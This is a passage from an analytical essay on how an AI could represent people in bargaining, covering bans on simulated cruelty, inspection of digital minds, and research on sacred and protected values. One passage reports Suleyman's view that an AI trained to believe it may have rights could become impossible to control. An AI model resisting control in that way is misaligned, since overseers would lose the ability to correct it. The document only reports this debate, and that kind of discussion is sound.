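If the bargaining succeeds, nobody suffers in the battles under either rule. Tomas loses 0.1 under a ban, whereas Miriam loses at least that much under permission, and possibly 250 times as much. Permission also protects the soldiers only if somebody like Miriam exists, knows about them and can give up enough to compensate Tomas. If she had only 0.05 to spare, Tomas would use the conscious soldiers.

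Permission also gives Tomas a reason to plan more cruel battles. Once Miriam has paid to prevent one, he can announce another, and at 25.05 each, four would cost her 100.2. Even at a price of 0.2, he gains more by planning a cruel battle and accepting payment not to stage it than by staging it. A ban on threats wouldn't necessarily stop him, because he really does prefer conscious soldiers, if only slightly. Ord expected people to stop making offers that did more harm than good, but each time Miriam refused to pay, a battle that she disvalues at 50 would go ahead. She could try to buy a single promise that covers all future battles, but Tomas's neighbours might then start planning battles too.

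A ban creates a different incentive, because Miriam loses nothing by objecting. She might say that the characters in Tomas's chess program suffer as well, and Tomas would lose out each time the others accepted such a claim.

### Bargaining strength or a guarantee

Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that people who want to protect animals should expect to use some of their bargaining strength on it. One of them might think it more just to guarantee their protection from the start, but other people might disagree, and the programmers have no particular reason to listen to her rather than to them. If the rest of humanity doesn't care either way, she can win protection without a guarantee, so the dispute is about cases where she wants protection and a majority doesn't. He thinks it reasonable for her to give something up in those cases, because the alternative is a fight over who gets to rule the world.

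The case for excluding animals depends mostly on this argument. Yudkowsky notes that his other reasons, the risk of a mistake and the chance that animals' extrapolated wishes would be horrible, could equally justify letting the project's contributors extrapolate only themselves.

The reply is that a victim's safety shouldn't depend on whether someone else bargains for it. A law against murder doesn't require the victim's friends to outbid the murderer. In the example of the battles, the person who cares about the soldiers has to give resources to the person who would hurt them. If many people care, each has a reason to let the others give up resources instead. Victims whom nobody has thought about get no protection.

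Arbital's argument supports denying animals a vote better than it supports requiring their defenders to make concessions to protect them. Every bargain starts from some rule about what the parties may do if talks fail, and a rule that permits cruelty is no more neutral than one that forbids it. A starting rule that forbids cruelty would protect the soldiers without giving them a vote. But somebody has to choose that rule, and Miriam could likewise ask for one that bans pleasure simulators.

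Severe suffering may be a special case because people with very different values want to avoid it. Shulman and Bostrom argue that humanity can thrive without creating extraordinarily bad lives, so a consensus policy should include measures to prevent them, even if humans lose something as a result. They make a similar case for sharing resources with *super-beneficiaries*, digital minds that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Suppose super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of everything and humans receive 0.01%. Someone who wants to maximize total well-being would find this about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would create enormous wealth. A ban on cruelty could be a similar compromise if those who gave it up lost as little as Tomas does.

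### What a universal floor would cover

A universal floor would be a minimum standard of treatment that applies in every domain. Bostrom and Shulman suggest two standards that could serve as one. The narrower standard is that nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment. The broader one is that people should try to avoid creating any mind that is likely to be miserable. The two give different results if the parties turn them into bans:

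| Case | Narrow ban | Broad ban |
|---|---|---|
| A villain torments conscious characters for fun | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| An AI's predictions of human behaviour contain miserable people | Does not apply | Forbids it if the misery was likely |
| Miserable workers approve of their own creation | Does not apply | Forbids it |
| Servants enjoy their servitude | Does not apply | Does not apply |

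The servants who enjoy their work pass both tests, although many people would find their lives degrading. A floor that protected them would have to be based on something other than suffering, such as dignity or freedom. Miriam's complaint about Tomas's simulator is based on a similar ideal, so extending the floor to protect the servants would bring back the disputes that separate domains were meant to end.

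Either ban would also need enforcement. An owner could create, imprison and torment minds inside a computer without anyone outside noticing. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house such minds, including private computers. They compare this to the services that protect children from abuse. The authorities might even need to monitor the private thoughts of AIs to prevent mind crime.

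One of their proposals would make inspection less intrusive by using a digital inspector that has full access to a computer, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories. Its code could be public so that everyone could check how it works. They also consider how parties who distrust each other could agree on an AI to enforce a treaty, and the same ideas could apply to an inspector. The parties could build the AI together, but this fails if one of them can hide a flaw that the other can't find. Instead, the less skilled party could design the AI and let the more skilled one examine it, provided the less skilled party can build one that is good enough.

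Inspection would still limit each party's sole control of its domain. Minds running a thousand times faster than humans could suffer for a thousand subjective years between yearly visits, so the inspector would have to be there constantly. Bostrom and Shulman also expect that rules on matters such as gambling and drugs might reach inside computers once most people live there. An inspector that could find tortured soldiers could also find pleasure simulators, so the parties would have to agree on what it may report as well as what it may see. Encryption might still let some owners hide their victims.

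### Which systems can suffer?

An inspector needs a way to tell which programs might be people. Arbital describes a *nonperson predicate*, a test that returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for many harmless programs, but it must never classify a person as a nonperson. A test that always returned "don't know" would meet this requirement, but a useful test would also have to clear some complex programs, including some that model human behaviour. This is difficult because even a program that seems to simulate only gravity could contain a computer that runs a person. The test must also reach its result without running any such person itself.

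A public dispute in 2026 shows how far apart people already are on this question. In January, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that called their moral status "deeply uncertain". CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reported that in October the company banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The ban applies only to extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and model testing. Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026) reports that the main form of enforcement is Claude's ability to end an abusive conversation. Tomas's soldiers would have no similar means of escape unless he gave them one.

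Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, rejects the idea behind such measures. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he states that AIs don't feel or suffer. He grants that the science of consciousness isn't settled but cites growing evidence that consciousness may arise only in living systems. Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, hold that a computer running the right kind of computation could be conscious, although they say it isn't obvious whether present AIs are. *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported in December that Microsoft wouldn't adopt comparable protections and that Suleyman would oppose them for as long as he held his position.

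Suleyman also argues that Claude's expressions of uncertainty about its own status are not evidence of anything, because Anthropic trained it on a document that expresses the same uncertainty. This is a good reason not to rely on a model's statements about itself, and it applies equally to a model trained to deny having feelings and to servants designed to say they are content. An inspector would need evidence that didn't depend on what the makers had taught their systems to say.

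Uncertainty about whether the soldiers can suffer need not prevent agreement on a floor. Suppose their suffering, if real, would have a badness of 50, and a ban would mean a loss of 0.1 for Tomas on the same scale because he has a harmless substitute. The ban is then worthwhile on average if the chance that they can suffer is above 0.1/50, or 0.2%. Without a substitute, his loss would be 2 and the threshold would rise to 4%. People who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 90% could therefore both support a ban wherever a good substitute existed.

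Someone who is certain that the soldiers feel nothing has no such reason to agree. Suleyman also sees a large risk in agreeing, because he thinks an AI trained to believe it may have rights could be impossible to control. The parties could reduce this risk by protecting digital minds without training them to believe anything about their own status. But this would answer only part of his objection, because he opposes treating models as though they had feelings at all.

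The parties to a bargain among idealized values would know more than we do, which might settle whether a given system is conscious but might not settle whose suffering matters. The 90% in Yudkowsky's scenario could know that their slaves suffer and still want to own them. If the floor needed everyone's consent, they could refuse it or demand concessions for accepting it, and the victims would again need a sponsor.

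## What happens to a bargain when one party will not trade a good at any price?

Miriam says that the hill with her ancestors' graves is not for sale. An AI that bargains for her needs to know what she means, because her refusal could express at least four attitudes:

- *A large but finite weight.* She values the hill so highly that nobody around her can offer enough, though a big enough offer would persuade her.
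- *Strict priority.* Keeping the hill intact comes before everything else. Other goods matter only when two options protect the hill equally well. Economists call this a *lexicographic* ranking, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.
- *A constraint on her own acts.* She must not sell the hill or dig it up, whatever the consequences, but she has no duty to stop everyone else from doing so.
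- *A refusal to compare.* She will not say that the hill is worth more than a meadow, or less, or the same.

Two questions help tell these attitudes apart. Would she dig up one grave if that were the only way to save ten others from a flood? Would she accept a one-in-a-billion risk that somebody damages the hill in exchange for a meadow?

| | Dig up one grave to save ten? | Accept the risk for a meadow? |
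|---|---|---|
| Finite weight | Yes | Yes, unless the hill is worth more than a billion meadows |
| Strict priority | Yes | No |
| Constraint on her own acts | No | Depends on whether taking the risk counts as harming the hill herself |
| Refusal to compare | Perhaps, since this weighs graves only against graves | She declines to answer |

### A very large weight

Suppose Miriam and Tomas each own half of the hill and half of a meadow. She values the whole hill at *M* and he values it at 0.5, while each values the whole meadow at 1. Half of either is worth half as much. If Miriam takes the whole hill and gives Tomas an amount *c* of meadow, she gains 0.5*M* − *c* and he gains *c* − 0.25. The Nash solution maximizes

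(0.5*M* − *c*) × (*c* − 0.25).

The product peaks at *c* = 0.125 + 0.25*M*, halfway between the two points where it is zero. But Miriam has only half a meadow to give, and she reaches that limit when *M* is 1.5.

| *M* | Meadow she gives up | Meadow she keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0 |

The more she cares about the hill, the more meadow she gives up for it, until she has none left and a higher *M* changes nothing. If she had 100 meadows, each worth 1 to both parties, she would give up about 25 of them at an *M* of 100.

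Under a rule that adds up utilities, she would instead get the hill as soon as *M* passed 0.5, without having to compensate Tomas, because moving meadow from one to the other leaves the total unchanged. If 1,000 other people each valued the hill at 0.5 as a shared park, she would still get it once *M* passed 500. She might get the meadow too. If selling it to pay for guards would cut the risk of losing the hill by one in a million, and *M* were 10 million, this use would be worth 10, which is ten times what the meadow is worth to Tomas. With a large enough *M*, everything that anybody owned would be spent on tiny improvements in the hill's safety.

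The Nash solution is not affected by this because it does not depend on the scale of each party's numbers. Nakada and Nakamura (2025) call this property scale invariance in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*. Dividing Miriam's numbers by 10 brings the meadow back to 1 and the hill to 1 million, so she still gets the hill and Tomas still gets the meadow.

A party can refuse to trade a good at any price even if she gives it only finite weight. Smith (2025) describes how in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, for a different case in which no number of headaches outweighs a death. Suppose the first meadow is worth 1 to Miriam, the second 1/2, the third 1/4, and so on. All the meadows in the world are then worth less than 2 to her, so if *M* is 2 she will never sell the hill for meadows. Yet she would accept a 1% risk to the hill in return for one meadow, since the risk lowers her expected utility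 by only 0.02. The ordinary Nash solution can handle such preferences.

### Strict priority and tiny risks

Representing strict priority requires a list of numbers for each outcome instead of a single number. In Miriam's case, the first number describes the hill and the second describes everything else. When outcomes are uncertain, she averages each number separately and compares the second averages only if the first are exactly equal. In Smith's example, somebody who ranks lives this way above headaches may not drive to the pharmacy for a friend's painkillers, because the trip has a one-in-100-million chance of killing someone.

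Giving a death infinite weight would be worse. Suppose a doctor must choose among three cures with a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. Infinity times any positive chance is still infinity, so the calculation treats all three as equally bad. The list of numbers ranks the cures correctly, but it lets the smallest risk of death outweigh any number of headaches. Almost anything Miriam does could slightly change the hill's chances of survival, so her house and garden would hardly ever affect her choices.

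Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, examines three ways to deal with uncertainty, both for strict priority and for absolute constraints on what a person may do:

- *Tolerate no risk.* Almost every act then becomes forbidden. A court that must never punish an innocent person could not convict anyone, because no verdict is completely certain.
- *Apply the rule only to certain violations.* The rule then almost never applies.
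- *Set a threshold.* Acts that are permissible separately can then be impermissible together. Suppose Miriam ignores risks to the hill below one in 100,000, and Tomas plans 1,000 projects that each carry a one-in-a-million risk. Every project passes, but together they carry a risk of about one in 1,000, a hundred times the limit.

An AI that used a threshold could therefore reach opposite verdicts depending on whether it assessed the projects separately or together. Smith also favours ignoring small enough risks, but would define them by how abnormal an event would be rather than how improbable it is.

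A constraint on Miriam's own acts could avoid some of this if it forbade only intentional damage, since she usually knows what she intends. But Huemer doubts that people can be certain even of their own intentions. The constraint would also leave unclear whether she may deliberately dig in a spot that has a 1% chance of being a grave.

### Why the usual Nash solution needs a substitute

Expected utility theory gets its numbers by comparing sure outcomes with gambles. It assumes *continuity*, meaning that if *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*. Strict priority violates this assumption. Let *A* be an intact hill plus a meadow, *B* an intact hill alone, and *C* a ruined hill. Miriam prefers *B* to any gamble with a chance of *C*, and a gamble with no chance of *C* is just *A*, which she prefers to *B*. No gamble is exactly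 as good as *B*, so no single scale of numbers can describe her choices under risk. The Nash solution multiplies one such number for each party, so it can't be calculated here.

*Two-person Bargaining with Lexicographic Preferences* (Glycopantis, 2019) avoids the problem by using Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson's definition of a Nash solution, which relies only on choices between gambles. One party may object to a proposed agreement by demanding a different one and accepting some risk that the talks collapse. The other party can answer the objection if they would rather hold out for the original agreement, at the same risk, than accept the new one for certain. An agreement is a Nash solution if every objection to it can be answered in this way.

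For the hill and the meadow, this definition gives the same result as any *M* of 1.5 or more. Suppose the proposed agreement gives Miriam the hill and one corner of the meadow. Tomas demands the corner and accepts a tiny risk that the talks collapse. A collapse would return her to half the hill, and for her any chance of that outweighs the corner, so she gives in. The only agreement that survives gives her the whole hill and him the whole meadow. If she had 100 meadows, she would lose all of them under strict priority, whereas she lost about 25 with an *M* of 100.

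Encarnacion (1981), in *A Lexicographic Arbitration Model*, proposes another substitute, a rule for an arbitrator, and proves that it is the only rule that satisfies five conditions. Four are analogous to Nash's, and the fifth is called "nonfavoritism". *Arbitration and Group Decision Under Uncertainty* (Encarnacion, 1983) extends Pareto optimality to lists of numbers, including for decisions under uncertainty.

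A refusal to compare is harder to accommodate. Nakada and Nakamura let a bargaining rule return several outcomes when it cannot rank them. Suppose it cannot rank an equal outcome against an unequal one with a higher total. If a better equal outcome becomes available, the rule can replace the old equal outcome with the new one and still return the unequal one. But only the group's ranking has gaps in this model. Each party still has a number for every outcome, and Miriam will not provide those numbers.

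If Miriam will not compare the hill with ten meadows, she ranks neither above the other, and a poorly designed procedure might count swapping them as a Pareto improvement.

### Two sacred claims to one place

The Temple Mount in Jerusalem shows how hard it is to divide the future when two parties hold the same place sacred. It is the holiest place for Jews and the third most important for Muslims, as Berkovits (2025) notes in *The Risk of Changing the Status Quo on the Temple Mount*. Some people would grieve if no new Temple ever stood there, while others would grieve if building one cost them the al-Aqsa mosque. A distant galaxy would not compensate either group for its loss.

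If both sides give strict priority to having the place for themselves, anything that raises one side's chance of getting it lowers the other's. They could still agree to avoid a war that might destroy the place, or trade other goods in ways that left each side's chances unchanged. More agreements are possible if both sides give the place a finite weight. Suppose neither side holds the place yet, and each values sole possession at *M* and shared possession at 0.3*M*. A fair lottery for sole possession is worth 0.5*M* to each, so both prefer it to sharing. If shared possession were worth 0.7*M*, both would prefer to share.

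| | Finite weight | Strict priority | Constraint on one's own acts | Refusal to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Can work if neither side already holds the place | Whoever has the better chance now refuses | Fails if joining the draw counts as giving the place up | Sets no price, but turns the place into a stake |
| Taking turns | Works if a turn keeps enough of the place's value | Fails if the other side's turn counts as a loss | Works if each side can follow its own rules | Can work if nobody pays for a turn |
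| A copy | Works if the copy is worth nearly as much | Fails if only the original counts | Leaves the duty to the original in force | May offend by treating the place as replaceable |
| Joint custody | Works if shared control is valuable enough | Works if both sides put the place's survival first, but not if they put control first | Works if the shared rules require no forbidden act | Works if neither side has to rank its claim against other goods |

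*ההגנה על מקומות קדושים* ("The Protection of Holy Places"), a Hebrew legal study, explains why offering a copy of a holy site, or taking turns using it, so often fails. It describes a holy site as unique, so that no other site or equivalent can replace it. An AI could reproduce Miriam's hill atom by atom, but the copy would not be the place where her family buried its dead. The study also regards any division of a site's use as a serious injury to its holiness.

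The anthropologist Richard Sosis is more hopeful about large territories. In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, he argues that people's idea of a sacred land is abstract and may not match the disputed ground, which leaves room to negotiate over it. He contrasts these lands with sacred spaces, such as houses of worship and cemeteries, which have clear boundaries and which people generally cannot divide, and Miriam's hill is a sacred space of this kind.

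The arrangement on the Temple Mount since 1967 divides rights instead of ground. According to JCFA, a Jerusalem research institute, the Israeli defence minister Moshe Dayan left the site's management to the Waqf, a Muslim religious trust, and let Jews visit but not pray. He reasoned that it was a place of prayer for Muslims but only a historical site for Jews. A Jew who considers prayer there sacred gives up much more under this compromise than one who shares Dayan's view.

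A religious limit on believers' own acts made the arrangement easier to keep. Inbari, a scholar of religion, recounts that Israel's Chief Rabbinate declared the whole Mount off limits to Jews until the Temple is built, although one rabbi wanted to map the areas they could enter. When leading rabbis later reissued the ban, JTA reported that its purpose was to avoid accidental desecration. The ban is close to Huemer's option of tolerating no risk. It reduces conflict here because Jews who obey it have no need for access today, though they can still hope for a new Temple.

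Ownership of a holy site may be harder to share than its use. In *Mine, Mine, All Mine* (2021), the law professor Marshall Breger writes that many people on both sides see sovereignty as all or nothing. He recalls that King Hussein of Jordan suggested to the US Congress in 1994 that sovereignty over Jerusalem's holy places belongs to God alone. If both sides accepted this, they could agree on who manages the sites without either conceding ownership to the other.

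### When the offer or the neighbour offends

People find some comparisons merely difficult, but feel that others betray a relationship. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, summarize this attitude as "to compare is to destroy". On this view, someone who puts a price on a friendship shows that they are not a true friend.

An offer of money can then prevent a deal. Suppose Tomas wants a footpath across the hill, which would raise his utility by 3 and lower Miriam's by 1. Ordinarily, a payment of 2 would leave each of them 1 better off. But suppose each unit of money she accepts for the hill also lowers her utility by 2 because she feels ashamed. A payment of 2 then leaves her at 2 − 1 − 4 = −3, and a larger one leaves her even worse off. If Tomas instead offers to tend the graves, which lowers his utility by 1 and raises hers by 2, he gains 2 overall and she gains 1. A model of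 the bargain therefore has to treat the form of a concession as part of the outcome.

An AI could calculate a price without mentioning it to Miriam. This would spare her feelings if she is hurt only by hearing the offer. But if she believes that the comparison itself betrays her ancestors, a delegate that assigns a value to *M* on her behalf has already made that comparison, and an idealized Miriam would know it had.

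A sacred value can also be a demand on other people. Breger observes that some religious people think their sacred ground loses its holiness if an outsider sets foot on it. Strict priority can take this form, but a constraint on one's own acts cannot. If Miriam gave strict priority to keeping Tomas out of his simulator, she would spend everything she had on watching him, since any reduction in the chance that he used it would outweigh all her other goods. If he were free to use it without a deal, he could charge her everything she owned for staying out. If he needed her permission, no offer could persuade her to give it, just as no offer could persuade Cederborg's Bob to accept an AI that spares heretics.

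Glycopantis analyzes bargaining when both sides have such priorities. Two people can divide a dollar, and each cares first that the other gets as little as possible and only then about their own share. If an agreement gives either of them money, one can raise an objection that the other cannot answer, so neither takes any of the dollar.

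## Are values that people call sacred really non-negotiable?

People who say they would never trade something don't always act that way. Psychologists have tested refusals like Miriam's by asking people to imagine exceptions, varying the risk of harm, and offering real money. Many refusals weaken when the harm is small or unlikely, or when a second sacred value is at stake. But an offer of money can harden a refusal, and some people still refuse even after thinking of a case that seems to justify an exception.

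### Taboo, routine and tragic trade-offs

A *routine trade-off* sets one ordinary good against another, as when a family pays someone to clean the house. A *taboo trade-off* sets a sacred value against an ordinary good, as when Tomas offers money for the hill. A *tragic trade-off* sets two sacred values against each other. Miriam would face one if she could save either her ancestors' graves or a drowning child, but not both.

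Fiske and Tetlock trace the taboo to the kind of relationship a good belongs to. They distinguish four kinds, in which people share things as a community, defer to rank, take equal turns, or trade at a price. People object when somebody applies the rules of one kind to another, and they usually object most to a price on something the community shares. Asking your mother for the bill after Thanksgiving dinner would hurt her, though the same question is normal in a restaurant. The boundaries vary between cultures and settings. In rural Burkina Faso, neighbours gladly work on each other's fields in return for beer and future help but would find an offer of wages insulting, even though many work for wages elsewhere.

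Part of the anger at such offers may rest on beliefs that could be wrong. Fiske and Tetlock report that outrage at markets in body organs and adoptions fell slightly when researchers assured people that everyone involved was reasonably well off. The people whose outrage fell had apparently feared that desperation would drive the poor to sell. Better information could remove that fear, but it would not change the view that organs should never have a price.

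*The psychology of the unthinkable* (Tetlock et al., 2000) reports the best-known experiment on taboo trade-offs. Participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator who can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a young boy named Johnny or on the hospital's other needs. They condemned him for choosing the other needs, and even when he saved Johnny, they thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time than if he decided at once. In a tragic version, where two boys needed the only available liver, they thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time. Miriam might likewise resent an AI that spent a simulated century weighing her hill against a meadow, even if it then left the hill alone.

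People may also refuse a trade-off because they fear blame. In a study that Fiske and Tetlock describe, participants played regulators deciding whether to allow a drug that would kill 100 or 300 people but save 300, 600 or 900. Those who had to answer publicly for their decision were much keener to postpone it for a year or pass it to another agency, even though the researchers had told them that a drug without the side effects would almost certainly not appear within that year.

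Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as routine or tragic. Robert could say, for example, that the $1 million would buy equipment to save other children. If that is true, the new description adds a fact that an idealized person would already know, but if the money would go on salaries, the description only hides the trade-off.

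### How firm are protected values?

The standard way to detect a protected value is to ask whether an act would be acceptable if its benefits were great enough. Somebody who answers that no benefit could be great enough has a protected value. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that such answers express rules about what a person may do, not judgments about how good the results are. In five studies, they found that refusing to trade a value tended to go with five other responses:

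- treating a small violation as being as bad as a large one;
- feeling responsible for one's own part in a violation, whatever other people do;
- seeing the matter as a moral obligation;
- becoming angry at the thought of a trade;
- denying that anyone needs to make such a trade.

These patterns appeared even when participants could not tell the researchers which values they had in mind, so a wish to look principled cannot fully explain them. The second response resembles a constraint on one's own acts. For example, people with a protected value for forests tend to say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would change nothing.

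Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested whether people maintain these refusals after thinking about them briefly. An interviewer read 50 students a list of 13 acts and asked which were unacceptable whatever the benefits. On average, the students gave this answer 57% of the time, ranging from 28% for eating tuna when tuna boats kill many dolphins to 90% for a company dumping its rubbish in a river. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would justify the acts they had ruled out. They found some for about half of those acts, but withdrew only about a tenth of their absolute answers.

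A later experiment had a better comparison, because some participants looked for counterexamples to only half of the items. On those items, the share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34%, while on the others it rose only from 46% to 47%. Across the whole experiment, participants who found a counterexample dropped their absolute answer in 17 cases and kept it in 16.

Someone who keeps their answer after seeing the counterexamples need not be inconsistent. Many of the counterexamples involved trading like for like, such as losing one species to save several. A person could accept that trade and still refuse to give up a species for any amount of money. Similarly, Miriam could move one grave to save ten without being willing to sell any of them.

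Baron and Leshner also asked 49 people to act as regulators and judge a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from a stomach ache in one in a million eaters to the extinction of several species. The possible benefits ranged from cheaper American wheat to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The table shows how often participants approved the wheat when the benefit was certain. Those with a protected value said the wheat would be acceptable only if it did no harm, or would be unacceptable even then.

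| Chance of harm | Approval without a protected value | Approval with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Approving the wheat at any risk, however small, seems to contradict the demand for no harm, but people may treat a chance of one in 10 million as zero. Baron and Leshner therefore also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125, for harms such as the painful death of a dolphin. Larger amounts made people less willing to approve, whether or not they had a protected value, and the difference in this effect between the two groups was not statistically significant. This counts against the claim that quantity doesn't matter to people with protected values. However, the table also shows that they failed to approve the wheat 57% of the time even at the lowest risk.

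People can often accept trading one protected value for another. Another 52 participants imagined being the US president and having to cut government programmes, such as famine relief or the protection of endangered species. In 66% of the conflicts between two protected programmes, they saw nothing immoral in cutting either one to spare the other. They called both cuts wrong in only 7%. They were about twice as likely to say that "choices like this can always be avoided" when both programmes were protected (23% against 12%). The experiment's loose definition of protected values included people who merely feared a slippery slope, so committed absolutists might find such conflicts harder.

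Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held", but other experiments complicate that conclusion. In the environmental scenarios of *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, people with strong protected values made the same choices whether the outcomes were presented as gains or losses, while people with few such values changed theirs. Those with strong protected values also tended to feel obliged to act, not just forbidden to do harm. However, *Protected values and omission bias* (1999) found that some people were more willing to sacrifice a value to prevent a loss than to obtain a gain.

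The measuring method can even reverse a result. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* compared two ways of eliciting preferences. People with protected values paid less attention to quantities than others did under one method, as earlier studies had found, but more under the other. An AI that relied on a single type of question could therefore mistake an effect of the question for a feature of Miriam's values.

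### When money makes a deal worse

Most of these participants were answering questions about distant problems. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed people whose homes and country were at stake: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. About half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

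The researchers first separated people who merely opposed a concession from those who rejected it no matter how much it would benefit their people. Forty-six percent of the settlers would never give up part of the "Land of Israel". About 80% of the refugees would never give up the Palestinian right to return to homes inside Israel, and 54% of the students treated both that right and Jerusalem as sacred.

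Each participant then judged one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. One version contained only the unwelcome concession, another added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side. These are examples from each group:

| Group | Basic deal | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Two states, with Israel giving up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to return |
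| Refugees | Two states, with Palestinians giving up the right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Two states, with Palestinians recognizing the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognizes the Palestinians' right to a state and apologizes for the wrongs done to them |

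The material benefit reduced opposition among people without a sacred value, but increased anger and support for violent resistance among those with one. In some versions the benefit was a life free of war or fear instead of money, and that also backfired.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on people with sacred values. They roughly halved the odds that students would express intense anger and disgust at the deal, and the odds that refugees would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. They cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers to about a quarter. People did not become more confident that the deal would work, so the concessions seem to have mattered for their own sake.

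These findings call for caution because the deals were hypothetical and the study measured anger and support for violence, not whether people would accept a deal. Ginges and colleagues also used one-tailed statistical tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and even these tests gave only weak evidence that settlers' support for violence fell. The payments came from an adversary or a foreign power, so some participants may have resented who was paying as much as the idea of a price, and the design cannot separate the two.

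A symbolic concession may also be hard for the side that makes it. The one that softened the settlers' opposition required Palestinians to give up the right of return, which most of the refugees considered sacred. An AI looking for such concessions would have to find ones that one side values highly and the other can bear to make. An apology might qualify. In a 2006 interview that Ginges and colleagues quote, the Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad said that if Israel apologized for the tragedy of 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating the right of return.

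Sacred values need not be old or religious. *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), a post on the blog The Dish, quotes the anthropologist Scott Atran as saying that the same backfire effect appeared over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which at first had no religious significance. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues studied that dispute through experiments in a survey of Iranians. Only a fairly small minority treated nuclear energy as sacred, but both rewards and penalties made that minority angrier and more opposed to a deal.

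Negotiators often leave sacred issues until last or try to outweigh them with material benefits. Atran and Axelrod argue against both approaches in *Reframing Sacred Values*, drawing on surveys of the populations involved and interviews with their leaders. *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation* reports that showing sadness may encourage cooperation when the issue is sacred, although it can look weak and invite exploitation in ordinary bargaining.

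In a newer method, people value whole packages that combine welcome and unwelcome terms. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians, and found that both groups valued 55 of 256 possible deals above the status quo. The favourites included freedom of movement, prisoner releases, unrestricted access to holy sites for everyone, and recognition of Israel as a Jewish nation state. These results suggest that a dispute over sacred things can leave room for agreement. But a deal that a group values on the whole may still be intolerable to some of its members, so giving each person a veto could rule out some of the 55.

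### When refusal has a cost

Some negotiation researchers doubt that sacred values exist. Gibson's *Making Sense of the Sacred* quotes Leigh Thompson's argument that, by the definition of a utility function, everyone "has their price". But someone who gives strict priority to one good has no ordinary utility function, so the definition can't rule such people out. Whether they exist should be tested in experiments where refusing a trade means giving something up.

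In *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (2009), Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues ran a role-playing exercise with 212 business students. In each pair, one student represented a logging company and the other a Native American tribe that held four groves of trees sacred. Before negotiating, some students wrote a passionate essay about their principles, while others wrote only about how they would approach the talks. If the talks failed, the dispute would go to court. The researchers told some pairs that each side thought it had a 25% chance of losing in court, and told others that each side thought it had a 75% chance of losing.

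| Each side's expected chance of losing in court | Talks that failed after the essay on principles | Talks that failed after the ordinary essay |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21% | 4% |
| 75% | 0% | 8% |

Principles thus led to more failed talks only when both sides felt able to walk away. (The difference between 0% and 8% was not statistically significant.) Tenbrunsel and colleagues suggest calling such issues "pseudo-sacred", because people stand on principle only when they would lose little by doing so.

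However, a tribe that cared only about its groves might behave in the same way. If it has a 75% chance of losing all four in court, it should expect to lose three on average, so a deal that sacrifices two is an improvement. If the chance is 25%, it should expect to lose only one on average, so the same deal is worse than going to court. Compromising when the alternative is worse can therefore be a way to protect a sacred value.

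The exercise is also weak evidence of how real tribes would behave. Before the students began, the score sheet for the tribe's negotiator already counted each lost grove as −800 points and each school the company paid for as 400, so two schools made up for one grove. The main difference is also small in absolute terms, at about five failed negotiations against one.

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) showed 43 people 62 pairs of opposing statements, from "You are a Pepsi drinker" to "You are willing to kill an innocent human being", and had them choose one from each pair. Participants could then sell any of their choices for real money by naming a price between $1 and $100, or refuse to put a choice up for sale. Two dice produced a random offer, and if it exceeded the price, the participant received money and had to sign a document containing the opposite statement.

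On average, people offered 59% of their choices for sale, though individuals ranged from 8% to 100%. In most decisions, they either asked for $1 or refused to sell, and few prices were near the maximum. They refused most often for statements about the sanctity of human life, especially children's lives. Participants sold their choices more often than they had said they would in hypothetical questions. Of those who had been in a brain scanner, 28 answered a follow-up survey 6 to 14 months later, and they made the same choice for 96% of the values they had refused to sell.

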